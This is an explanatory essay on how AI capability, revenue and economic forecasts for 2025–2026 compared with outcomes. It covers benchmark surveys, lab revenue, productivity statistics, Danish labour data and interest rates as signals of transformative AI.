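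Forecasts for 2025 were much better. The website AI Digest surveyed 421 people between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025. According to its article *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, AI Digest recruited respondents through its mailing list and social media, so they followed AI closely. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The results below come from Epoch AI.

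| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

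A score of 1 on RE-Bench matches a strong human solution. The largest error was on Cybench, where some respondents thought AI companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores. AI Digest had also given them an outdated starting point, because a US government institute had already measured 45%. On SWE-bench Verified, the forecast of 88% may have been impossible to reach because of flawed problems in the benchmark.

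The overall FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly by luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 24%. That was already above the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. People who answered afterward guessed somewhat too high, and the two errors largely canceled out.

AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. Respondents gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act independently, and only 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and OpenAI raised all three.

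Accurate benchmark forecasts would be weak evidence that AI is on course to match people at everything in 2030, the median respondent's date, though AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says they would "naively" suggest it. According to Epoch AI, respondents who expected AI to reach that level after 2030 predicted the benchmarks about as well as those who expected it sooner, so the scores give no reason to prefer the earlier date.

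Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster now at METR, came third in the survey. In the scorecard on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she found she had been too optimistic about nearly every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, because she had registered her forecasts a week before o3.

Her forecast for 2026 was probably too cautious. On January 14 she predicted that the longest time horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80% chance of at least 15. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours. Weeks later Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* she guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also reports faster progress in agentic coding than its forecasters had expected.

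Cotra's original forecast may never get a proper test, because METR's tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. She had warned in January that METR would need new tasks to measure even 24 hours.

Longer-term forecasts of capability look even more cautious. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) regularly surveyed 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organizations. The median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, while Cotra expected about 80% by the end of 2026. The median expert also gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. A quarter of the experts put the chance below 30%. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, was proved with AI in November 2026, 14 years before the forecast's end date.

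### Revenue forecasts

The respondents to AI Digest's survey did much worse on revenue. Their median forecast was that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would together have annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the result was $30.4 billion. (They made the opposite mistake about public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem. About 0.6% did.)

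Part of the error came from the survey. AI Digest gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the figure for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow by a factor of 3.4, which would have produced about $22 billion from the correct starting point. The outdated figure accounts for about 40% of the $14.4 billion shortfall. The rest arose because revenue grew by a factor of about 4.8 rather than 3.4.

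The respondents were also overconfident. Some of them gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For revenue, only 58% of the ranges contained it. For the five benchmarks, the share was between 70% and 87%.

Cotra forecast $17 billion. She first thought she had misread the question as being about total sales during 2025, which were about $17 billion, but then realized that she had multiplied AI Digest's starting figure by a growth rate. She overestimated benchmark progress and underestimated how useful the systems would be, the opposite of what AI forecasters are usually accused of.

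Cotra raised her forecast sharply for 2026, but it will probably still be too low. Her median for the same three companies in December 2026 was $110 billion, with a 20th percentile of $60 billion and an 80th of $300 billion. She described that median as roughly a fivefold increase, but it is only 3.6 times the 2025 figure. A fivefold increase would give about $150 billion.

The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached about $105 billion by August, according to *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). Anthropic reported run-rate revenue of about $81 billion as of October 31, in a filing described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* puts OpenAI at roughly $50 billion in September. Together, these two figures come to about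 $131 billion, which is above Cotra's median even without xAI, though well inside her range.

These totals are approximate because Anthropic and OpenAI calculate annualized revenue differently. Investors had estimated OpenAI's at $70 billion, which was $20 billion too high, because they treated its figures like Anthropic's. Annualized revenue is also much higher than actual sales when a company is growing fast. Anthropic's was $9 billion at the end of 2025, but its revenue for the whole year was $4.6 billion, according to Business Today. A forecaster who doesn't specify the measure can therefore be wrong by a factor of two even after judging the business correctly.

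Investors have also struggled to forecast AI revenue. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* reports that they cut their year-end forecasts for Anthropic to about $74 billion after its growth slowed. If the forecasts were for annualized revenue, Anthropic had passed that figure by the end of October. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the company warns in its filing that growth may slow.

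You and Bye suggest that coding agents became useful enough in late 2025 to cross a threshold, much as chatbots did with ChatGPT in 2022. If that explains the recent growth, growth could slow soon unless AI crosses another threshold, such as handling large projects or office work outside programming. A forecast that extends a smooth curve will be too low when AI crosses such a threshold and too high once customers have finished adopting what it made possible.

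### A report that grades its own predictions

The State of AI Report, an annual review written by investors, has one of the longest public records of AI predictions. Its writers make about ten each year and grade them the next. The report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses since 2018, a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. The latest batch did worse, with 2 hits, 5 partial hits and 3 misses.

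The writers graded their own predictions, sometimes generously. In 2021 they predicted that a new type of image-recognition model would match the best ImageNet score with a tenth of the parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They counted this as correct after a model scored 89.5%, against a record of 90.9%, with about a fifth of the parameters. They also counted as correct a prediction that an AI-generated song would reach the top ten of a major American or Spotify chart, partly because one had reached number 27 in Germany.

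Other grades are strict. In 2021, the writers predicted that Anthropic would become a third major center of AGI research within a year. They marked this as a miss, though Anthropic clearly became one later. In 2019, the year Elon Musk forecast a million robotaxis for 2020, they correctly predicted that self-driving cars would stay largely in research and development.

A success rate of about half is hard to interpret because the writers gave no probabilities, and that rate would be more impressive for unlikely events than for likely ones. None of the 69 predictions is about employment, wages or productivity. Many are about investments, company deals and new models, which investors follow closely and can check within a year.

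### Growth and employment

Forecasters who address the wider economy expect modest changes. The median member of Murphy and colleagues' panel expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030. As with AI Digest's revenue question, the panel started from an outdated figure. Murphy and colleagues told the experts that the share was 2%, but a later version of the source study implies about 4%. The forecast was therefore nine times the figure the experts saw, but only about four times the updated one.

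The panel also forecast junior hiring at 15 large technology companies. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expects the share of new hires with a year's experience or less to stay near its current low level through 2040. Most of these experts therefore do not expect even rapid progress in coding to lower the share much.

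The most detailed growth forecasts come from Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Their survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and covered 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and policy organizations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). The median forecast in every group was 2.5% annual US growth, half a point above the usual official and private forecasts for the next few years.

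Karger and colleagues then asked what would happen if AI improved slowly, moderately or rapidly by 2030. In the slow case, AI could do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. METR's measurements suggest AI had already reached about that level on tidy software tasks in 2026. In the rapid case, AI would do most mental and physical tasks better than people, and as cheaply and reliably as people do them now.

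| US forecast | Expected overall | If AI improves rapidly |
|---|---|---|
| Annual growth in GDP | 2.5% | 3.5% by 2050 (economists), about 4% (experts as a whole) |
| Share of adults working or looking for work by 2050, now 62% | Small decline, in line with an aging population | 55% |

The experts attributed about half of the fall from 62% to 55%, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI. If the economy grew at 3.5% a year instead of 2.5%, it would be about 27% larger after 25 years. But even in the rapid case, the economists expected changes with precedents in the last century, such as the fast growth after the Second World War.

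Karger and colleagues also found that disagreement about what very capable AI would do to the economy explained more of the difference between experts' forecasts than disagreement about how fast AI would improve. For example, two economists might both give rapid progress a 20% chance, but one might expect it to bring 3% growth and the other 6%. So even if everyone knew the 2030 benchmark scores today, most of the disagreement about the economy would remain.

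Revenue can also exceed every forecast for years without much effect on economic growth. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose by about $100 billion in the first ten months of 2026, about a thousandth of the world economy. If all of it were new output, it would have raised world growth by about 0.1 percentage points. The true contribution could be smaller, because some customers have switched from other software or freelancers. It could also be larger, because users may gain much more than they pay.

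You and Bye calculate how long this could last. If revenue started at a thousandth of the world economy and tripled every year, it would equal today's world economy after

$$t = \frac{\ln 1000}{\ln 3} \approx 6.3 \text{ years}$$

They do not consider this a reasonable forecast, because growth will almost certainly slow before then. At the calculated pace, AI revenue would be 0.3% of today's world economy after one year, 0.9% after two and 2.7% after three. Even that fast, it would take two or three years to stand out clearly in figures for world growth.

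Employment could change earlier or later than growth, because a company can pay for AI and keep its staff, or cut staff while spending little on AI. A forecast that AI "will matter economically by 2028" could therefore already be true of AI companies' revenue in 2026 but false of national employment in 2028.

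## AI progress and national economic statistics

Well before ChatGPT, economists noticed that AI was improving on benchmarks without a matching improvement in economic statistics. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2017) pointed out that AI had overtaken people at labeling ImageNet's photographs. On a standard speech-recognition test, where people get about 5% wrong, AI's error rate had fallen from 8.5% to 5.5% in a year. Yet US labor productivity, or output per hour of work, grew by only 1.3% a year from 2005 to 2016, compared with 2.8% from 1995 to 2004. Productivity growth also slowed in 28 of the 29 other countries with comparable figures.

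Their paper dates from September 2017, the same month Khosla spoke to economists in Toronto. They quote him as one of the technology leaders who expected a rapid acceleration within 10 to 20 years.

### Four explanations for the gap

Brynjolfsson and colleagues considered four explanations: false hopes, mismeasurement, concentrated gains and delay.

If hopes for AI were false, productivity growth would stay low. Many earlier technologies had fallen short of expectations, including nuclear power, which was supposed to be too cheap to meter. In 1967, Marvin Minsky predicted that researchers would largely solve the problem of AI within a generation, but in 1984 he warned businesses about enthusiasm for AI.

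Mismeasurement would mean that people already enjoy the gains but statistics don't count them, for example because social networks are free. Brynjolfsson and colleagues doubted that this explained much of the slowdown. Statistics left out free benefits in earlier decades too, so they would have to leave out far more now than before to create a false slowdown.

A newer version of the argument concerns AI itself. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) reports an estimate by Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey that spending on AI computing power is about $250 billion a year. They also note that each dollar buys more computing than it used to. That spending is at most 0.8% of the roughly $31 trillion US GDP. Even if statistics understated its real growth by 50 percentage points a year, they would miss no more than 0.4 points of GDP growth.

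The third possibility was that a few firms capture the gains while others waste resources competing for them. Two of the most profitable uses of AI in 2017 were targeting advertisements and trading securities, where one firm's gain is often another's loss. If two retailers each spend $1 million on AI to win customers from each other, AI companies' revenue rises by $2 million, but the retailers may sell no more than before.

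Brynjolfsson and colleagues thought delay was the most important explanation. It takes time to install enough of a new technology to affect national figures, and longer to discover and make the other changes it requires. They warned that effects that are easy to foresee may still be far off. But this explanation can't be disproved unless it includes a date by which the effects should appear.

### How long electricity and computers took

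Before electricity, one large steam engine drove a whole factory through belts and gears. Owners at first used electricity only to replace the steam engine, which helped little. The large gains came once they put power wherever they needed it and rearranged the factory around the assembly line. That took 40 years, according to AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the text of a talk by Arvind Narayanan. Rinehart's US Senate testimony (2026), which draws on the economic historian Paul David, dates the change in factories to after 1914–17.

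Computers took about as long to raise productivity. Businesses bought their first ones in the early 1950s, but in 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. US productivity growth picked up in about 1995, more than 40 years after those first purchases and 24 years after the first microprocessor, in 1971. The faster growth lasted only about ten years, and the economist Robert Gordon considers it a one-off.

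Two examples do not establish a normal delay, especially as both technologies succeeded.

### The productivity J-curve

In 2021 Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson made the delay explanation more precise with the productivity J-curve. Statisticians count a machine that a firm buys as part of the economy's output, but they mostly don't count retraining staff or redesigning procedures, which are also investments.

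Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce goods worth $100,000 a year. It adopts AI and has 10 of them spend two years retraining colleagues and redesigning procedures. The other 90 become 5% more productive in the second year, and by the third year all 100 are 10% more productive than at the start.

| Year | Employees making goods | Measured output | Measured output per employee | Output if reorganization counted |
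|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | $10.0 million | $100,000 | $10.0 million |
| 1 | 90 | $9.0 million | $90,000 | $10.0 million |
| 2 | 90 | $9.45 million | $94,500 | $10.45 million |
| 3 | 100 | $11.0 million | $110,000 | $11.0 million |

The last column values each reorganizing employee's work at $100,000 a year. Measured productivity falls by 10% in the first year, although the firm is producing as much as before if this work is counted. In the third year, measured productivity rises by 16.4%, although the true increase is 5.3%. A national curve would be smoother because firms start reorganizing at different times.

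A firm whose AI was useless would show the same 10% drop in year 1, so low productivity growth is not evidence that a J-curve is under way. Researchers would need to measure the retraining and reorganization directly to distinguish the two cases early.

### Growth from building AI

AI can raise national output when companies build data centers and when other firms use AI to produce more. Construction adds to output even if the data centers later stand empty, so only the second effect requires AI to be useful.

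The United States is spending about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, on data centers and the equipment in them. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate how much this has added to GDP. By the third quarter of 2026, the spending was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but he assumes that 75% of the extra goes to imports, which do not add to US output. The rest has raised GDP by about 0.3%. The boom in share prices has also made households richer and more willing to spend, bringing the total increase to about 0.6%. The estimates come from one model, as Furman stresses, and exclude any productivity gains.

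Imports also explain why earlier estimates differed so much. The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* (2026) reports that some economists credited AI investment with 92% of US growth in 2025, while Goldman Sachs put its contribution at "basically zero".

US statisticians count some American work as imports, according to Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026). Nvidia designs chips in the United States, pays foreign contractors to make them and sells them to foreign server makers. Suppose it pays $10,000 for a chip and sells it for $40,000, and a US data center then buys a server containing the chip for $50,000. US statisticians add $50,000 of investment and subtract $50,000 of imports, so the sale contributes nothing to GDP. But Nvidia created $30,000 of that value in the United States, and no export category includes it. The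 agency that compiles the figures confirmed that it does not collect the necessary data.

Epoch AI estimates that US growth over the past year was about 0.3 percentage points higher than reported. Furman's 0.3% is a different measure, the total addition to GDP so far. Epoch AI's 0.3 points are missing from a single year's growth, and the shortfall in reported GDP would accumulate if Nvidia's profits kept rising at the same pace. If those profits leveled off, reported GDP would still be too low, but its growth rate would be right. The two figures can't simply be added, but Epoch AI's argument suggests that Furman's estimate is too low because it treats all imported equipment as foreign production.

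Building AI has also affected prices. The New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics (2026) reports that demand from AI companies has raised costs, and that these increases are now reaching buyers of consumer electronics. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that the price increases are large enough to raise overall inflation.

### Growth from using AI

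The evidence on the effects of AI use is much weaker. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve conclude that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far. US productivity growth has risen in recent years, but they think most of the causes predate generative AI. Furman believes a small gain has begun, though he calls the signs "debatable and not large".

Labor productivity can be a misleading measure of AI's effect on efficiency because it rises whenever workers get more equipment, and data centers add a lot of equipment. It grew by about 2.5% over the year to early 2026, according to CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. Total factor productivity, adjusted for how intensively firms used their existing staff and machines, grew by 0.07%. One year of this measure is noisy, but it doesn't support the idea that AI is already making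 the whole economy more efficient.

Executives are more optimistic. INDmoney's *US GDP Growth Slows to 1.5%* describes an Atlanta Fed survey in which nearly 750 executives expected AI to raise labor productivity at their companies by about 3% in 2026. Their revenue and employment forecasts implied a gain of only 1.9%. Some of the difference may be time savings that do not lead to more sales. Even a 1.9% gain would be large across the economy, but these are expectations, and companies that have invested in AI have a reason to expect a financial return.

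### Stanford's twelve indicators

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Transformation Tracker* assesses whether AI is changing the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but far faster. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues at the lab follow twelve indicators that should rise if it is. Their ratings for July 1, 2026 show "no decisive evidence" of such a transformation.

| Rating | Indicators |
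|---|---|
| Strong evidence | Share of income going to owners of capital; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild evidence | Real interest rates; computing equipment as a share of all equipment; software relative to research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Output growth; labor productivity growth; total factor productivity growth; energy consumption; two measures of how much of the money spent on a product reaches capital owners along its supply chain |
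| Contradictory evidence | None |

For each indicator, the researchers fit a statistical model to data up to 2019 and simulate later values without a transformation. An actual value above 95% of the simulations counts as strong evidence of a transformation, one between 80% and 95% as mild evidence, and one in the bottom 20% as contradictory evidence. Among twelve indicators, chance alone would produce about 0.6 strong ratings, 1.8 mild and 2.4 contradictory. The actual counts of 2, 4 and 0 favor a transformation somewhat more than chance would, but the comparison is rough because several indicators measure overlapping things.

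The two strong ratings are less impressive than they sound, because both indicators had been rising steadily for decades. The simulations hold each indicator flat at its 2010 level, so either one can be rated strong just by continuing to rise. The indicators closest to what people would notice, growth in output and productivity, are all neutral. But the standard is extremely demanding, and AI could add half a percentage point to annual growth without looking like an industrial revolution.

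### Pay and hours in Denmark

Data on individual workers can reveal effects too small to show up in national statistics. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that chatbots should affect early, including accountants, software developers and teachers. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, then compared how these changed for chatbot users and similar non-users.

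By December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, chatbots had made no detectable difference to pay or hours. The estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. The first version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), ruled out effects above 1% and reported average time savings of 3%, little of which reached workers' pay. AI could therefore have raised productivity somewhat without raising pay, but the study has no recent data on firms' output to test this.

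The revised version focuses more on how work changed. About 17% of users at workplaces that promoted chatbots had taken on new tasks because of them, such as checking AI output, compared with 8% elsewhere. Where employers encouraged use and provided both tools and training, 19% of workers said they saved more than an hour a day. Training workers and changing their tasks are the kind of uncounted investment that the J-curve assumes, so these findings make a later gain more plausible, though they don't show that it will come.

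Employment of young workers in AI-exposed occupations fell in Denmark, as it did among young software developers in the United States. But the Danish decline was no larger at workplaces that had adopted chatbots than at others, which is evidence against AI as the main cause up to 2024.

The evidence has two important limits. The data end before coding agents became widely available in 2025. Comparing users with non-users in the same occupation would also miss a fall in demand that hurt both groups, such as when clients stop hiring translators and use free translation software instead.

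### How fast AI will spread

Kapoor and colleagues expect the speed of AI's economic effects to depend mainly on how fast people and organizations change. In his talk, Narayanan says organizations will take decades to restructure their work around AI and have barely started, even in software. Writing code was perhaps a third of a software engineer's work. If AI did that third instantly and the rest took as long as before, output per engineer would rise by at most half. Narayanan also reports that the reliability of leading AI agents improved by only 5 to 10 percentage points over about two years, while their accuracy rose dramatically. A firm can easily use an agent that always succeeds on the same 70% of tasks by giving it only those, but it must constantly check one that fails unpredictably on 30%.

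Others expect a much shorter delay. Factory owners had to buy motors and wiring, but AI reaches most office workers through software and devices they already have. In Denmark, about 40% of workers had used chatbots on the job even where their employers did nothing to encourage it. Unlike electric motors, AI can also help with its own installation, by writing the code that connects it to a company's old databases or drafting new procedures. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years.

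The argument that AI will spread quickly is stronger for installing it than for reorganizing work around it. An AI agent can draft a new procedure in minutes, but managers still have to agree on it and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Testing a new drug on patients takes 10 to 15 years, however quickly AI discovers it. Only 7% of the Danish workers without employer support used chatbots daily, so easy access had not yet led to heavy use.

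Narayanan overstates the case for stability when he says translators' employment has held up despite near-human machine translation. Their share of US employment is almost 20% below its peak.

The two views imply different outcomes for firms. If reorganization limits how quickly gains arrive, firms with the same AI should get very different results depending on how they have changed their work, and a better model should do little for a firm that has changed nothing. If AI can do most of the reorganizing, that firm should catch up soon after buying the better model, and the delay should shrink with each model generation. Among firms that began hiring AI staff after 2012, productivity gains took 6 to 12 years to appear. Similar gains by 2028 at ordinary firms that adopted agents in 2025 would support the view that AI can do most of the reorganizing.

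They also imply different dates for when the gains would appear in national statistics. Narayanan expects work to look fundamentally different in a couple of decades, so much of the gain could come in the 2040s. If the delay is short, productivity growth should rise clearly by about 2030. The figures for 2026 fit either view, because even a five-year delay from the arrival of capable agents would not be over. Wall Street forecasters expect little change soon. The Business Times' *Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades* (2026) reports forecasts of 1.9% to 2.5% growth for 2027, and Goldman Sachs does not expect AI's displacement of workers to speed up before 2028.

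### Interest rates as a rival signal

Bond investors have money at stake and revise their views every day, so their expectations might give earlier warning than talent flows or benchmarks. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that real interest rates, which are rates after inflation, should rise if investors expect AI to transform the economy. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. Borrowers then have to offer more to attract savings. In the simplest model, the real rate is

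$$r = \rho + m + \gamma g$$

Here $\rho$ is people's impatience, $m$ is the yearly risk of extinction, $g$ is expected growth in consumption per person, and $\gamma$ measures how quickly the value of extra money falls as people get richer. With $\rho$ at 1%, no extinction risk and $\gamma$ at 1, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 5% raises the rate from 3% to 6%. A 3% yearly risk of extinction would raise it by the same amount if expected growth stayed at 2%, so a high rate cannot show whether investors expect AI to go well or badly.

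Chow, Halperin and Mazlish found that higher real interest rates had been followed by faster growth in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. In the online post that became their paper, they noted that 30- to 50-year real rates were low and concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly wrong.

There is room between those two conclusions. Suppose investors see a 10% chance that, within 30 years, AI will make an extra dollar worthless to them because they are either dead or immensely rich. A bond that pays out in 30 years is then worth 10% less today, and its yield rises by

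$$\frac{-\ln(1-0.1)}{30} \approx 0.35 \text{ percentage points a year}$$

Inflation fears or government borrowing can easily move rates by that much. A 50% chance of transformative AI would raise them by 2.3 points, which would be hard to miss. Low long-term rates are therefore good evidence that investors do not consider transformative AI likely, though they may still see a small chance of it. Rates can also rise because companies are borrowing to build data centers, whatever anyone believes about the results.

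Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, tracked US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. Contrary to the prediction, long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

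To check whether this was luck, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates and measured yields around those instead. After correcting for the number of bonds tested, a result this extreme would occur by chance about 4% of the time over a window of 15 trading days on either side, and 13% of the time over 30 days on either side. A test with different assumptions gave 8% and 15% for the same two windows. The evidence of a link is therefore moderate.

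The meaning of the link is even less clear. In a simple model, the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or limitless abundance, by about 0.1 points. Across 30 releases, the drop in expected growth would add up to 1.5 points, which is implausible unless other news kept pushing expectations back up.

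Falling yields may also be compatible with optimism. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model by Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. In such a model, AI's gains can go mainly to shareholders, so the people whose saving sets bond prices expect to be poorer and save more. Another explanation, from Howard Kung and his co-authors, is that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. Björkegren (2025) found in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* that yields rise around the release of models that anyone can download, so who controls the technology may also matter.

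Companies' investment suggests a more optimistic outlook than the simplest reading of bond yields does. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) argue that technology firms' spending makes sense only if they expect fast economic growth, though with great uncertainty. If yields fell by a tenth of a percentage point after the next model release, an investor could interpret the drop as a sign of slower growth, less danger, greater inequality or safer government debt.
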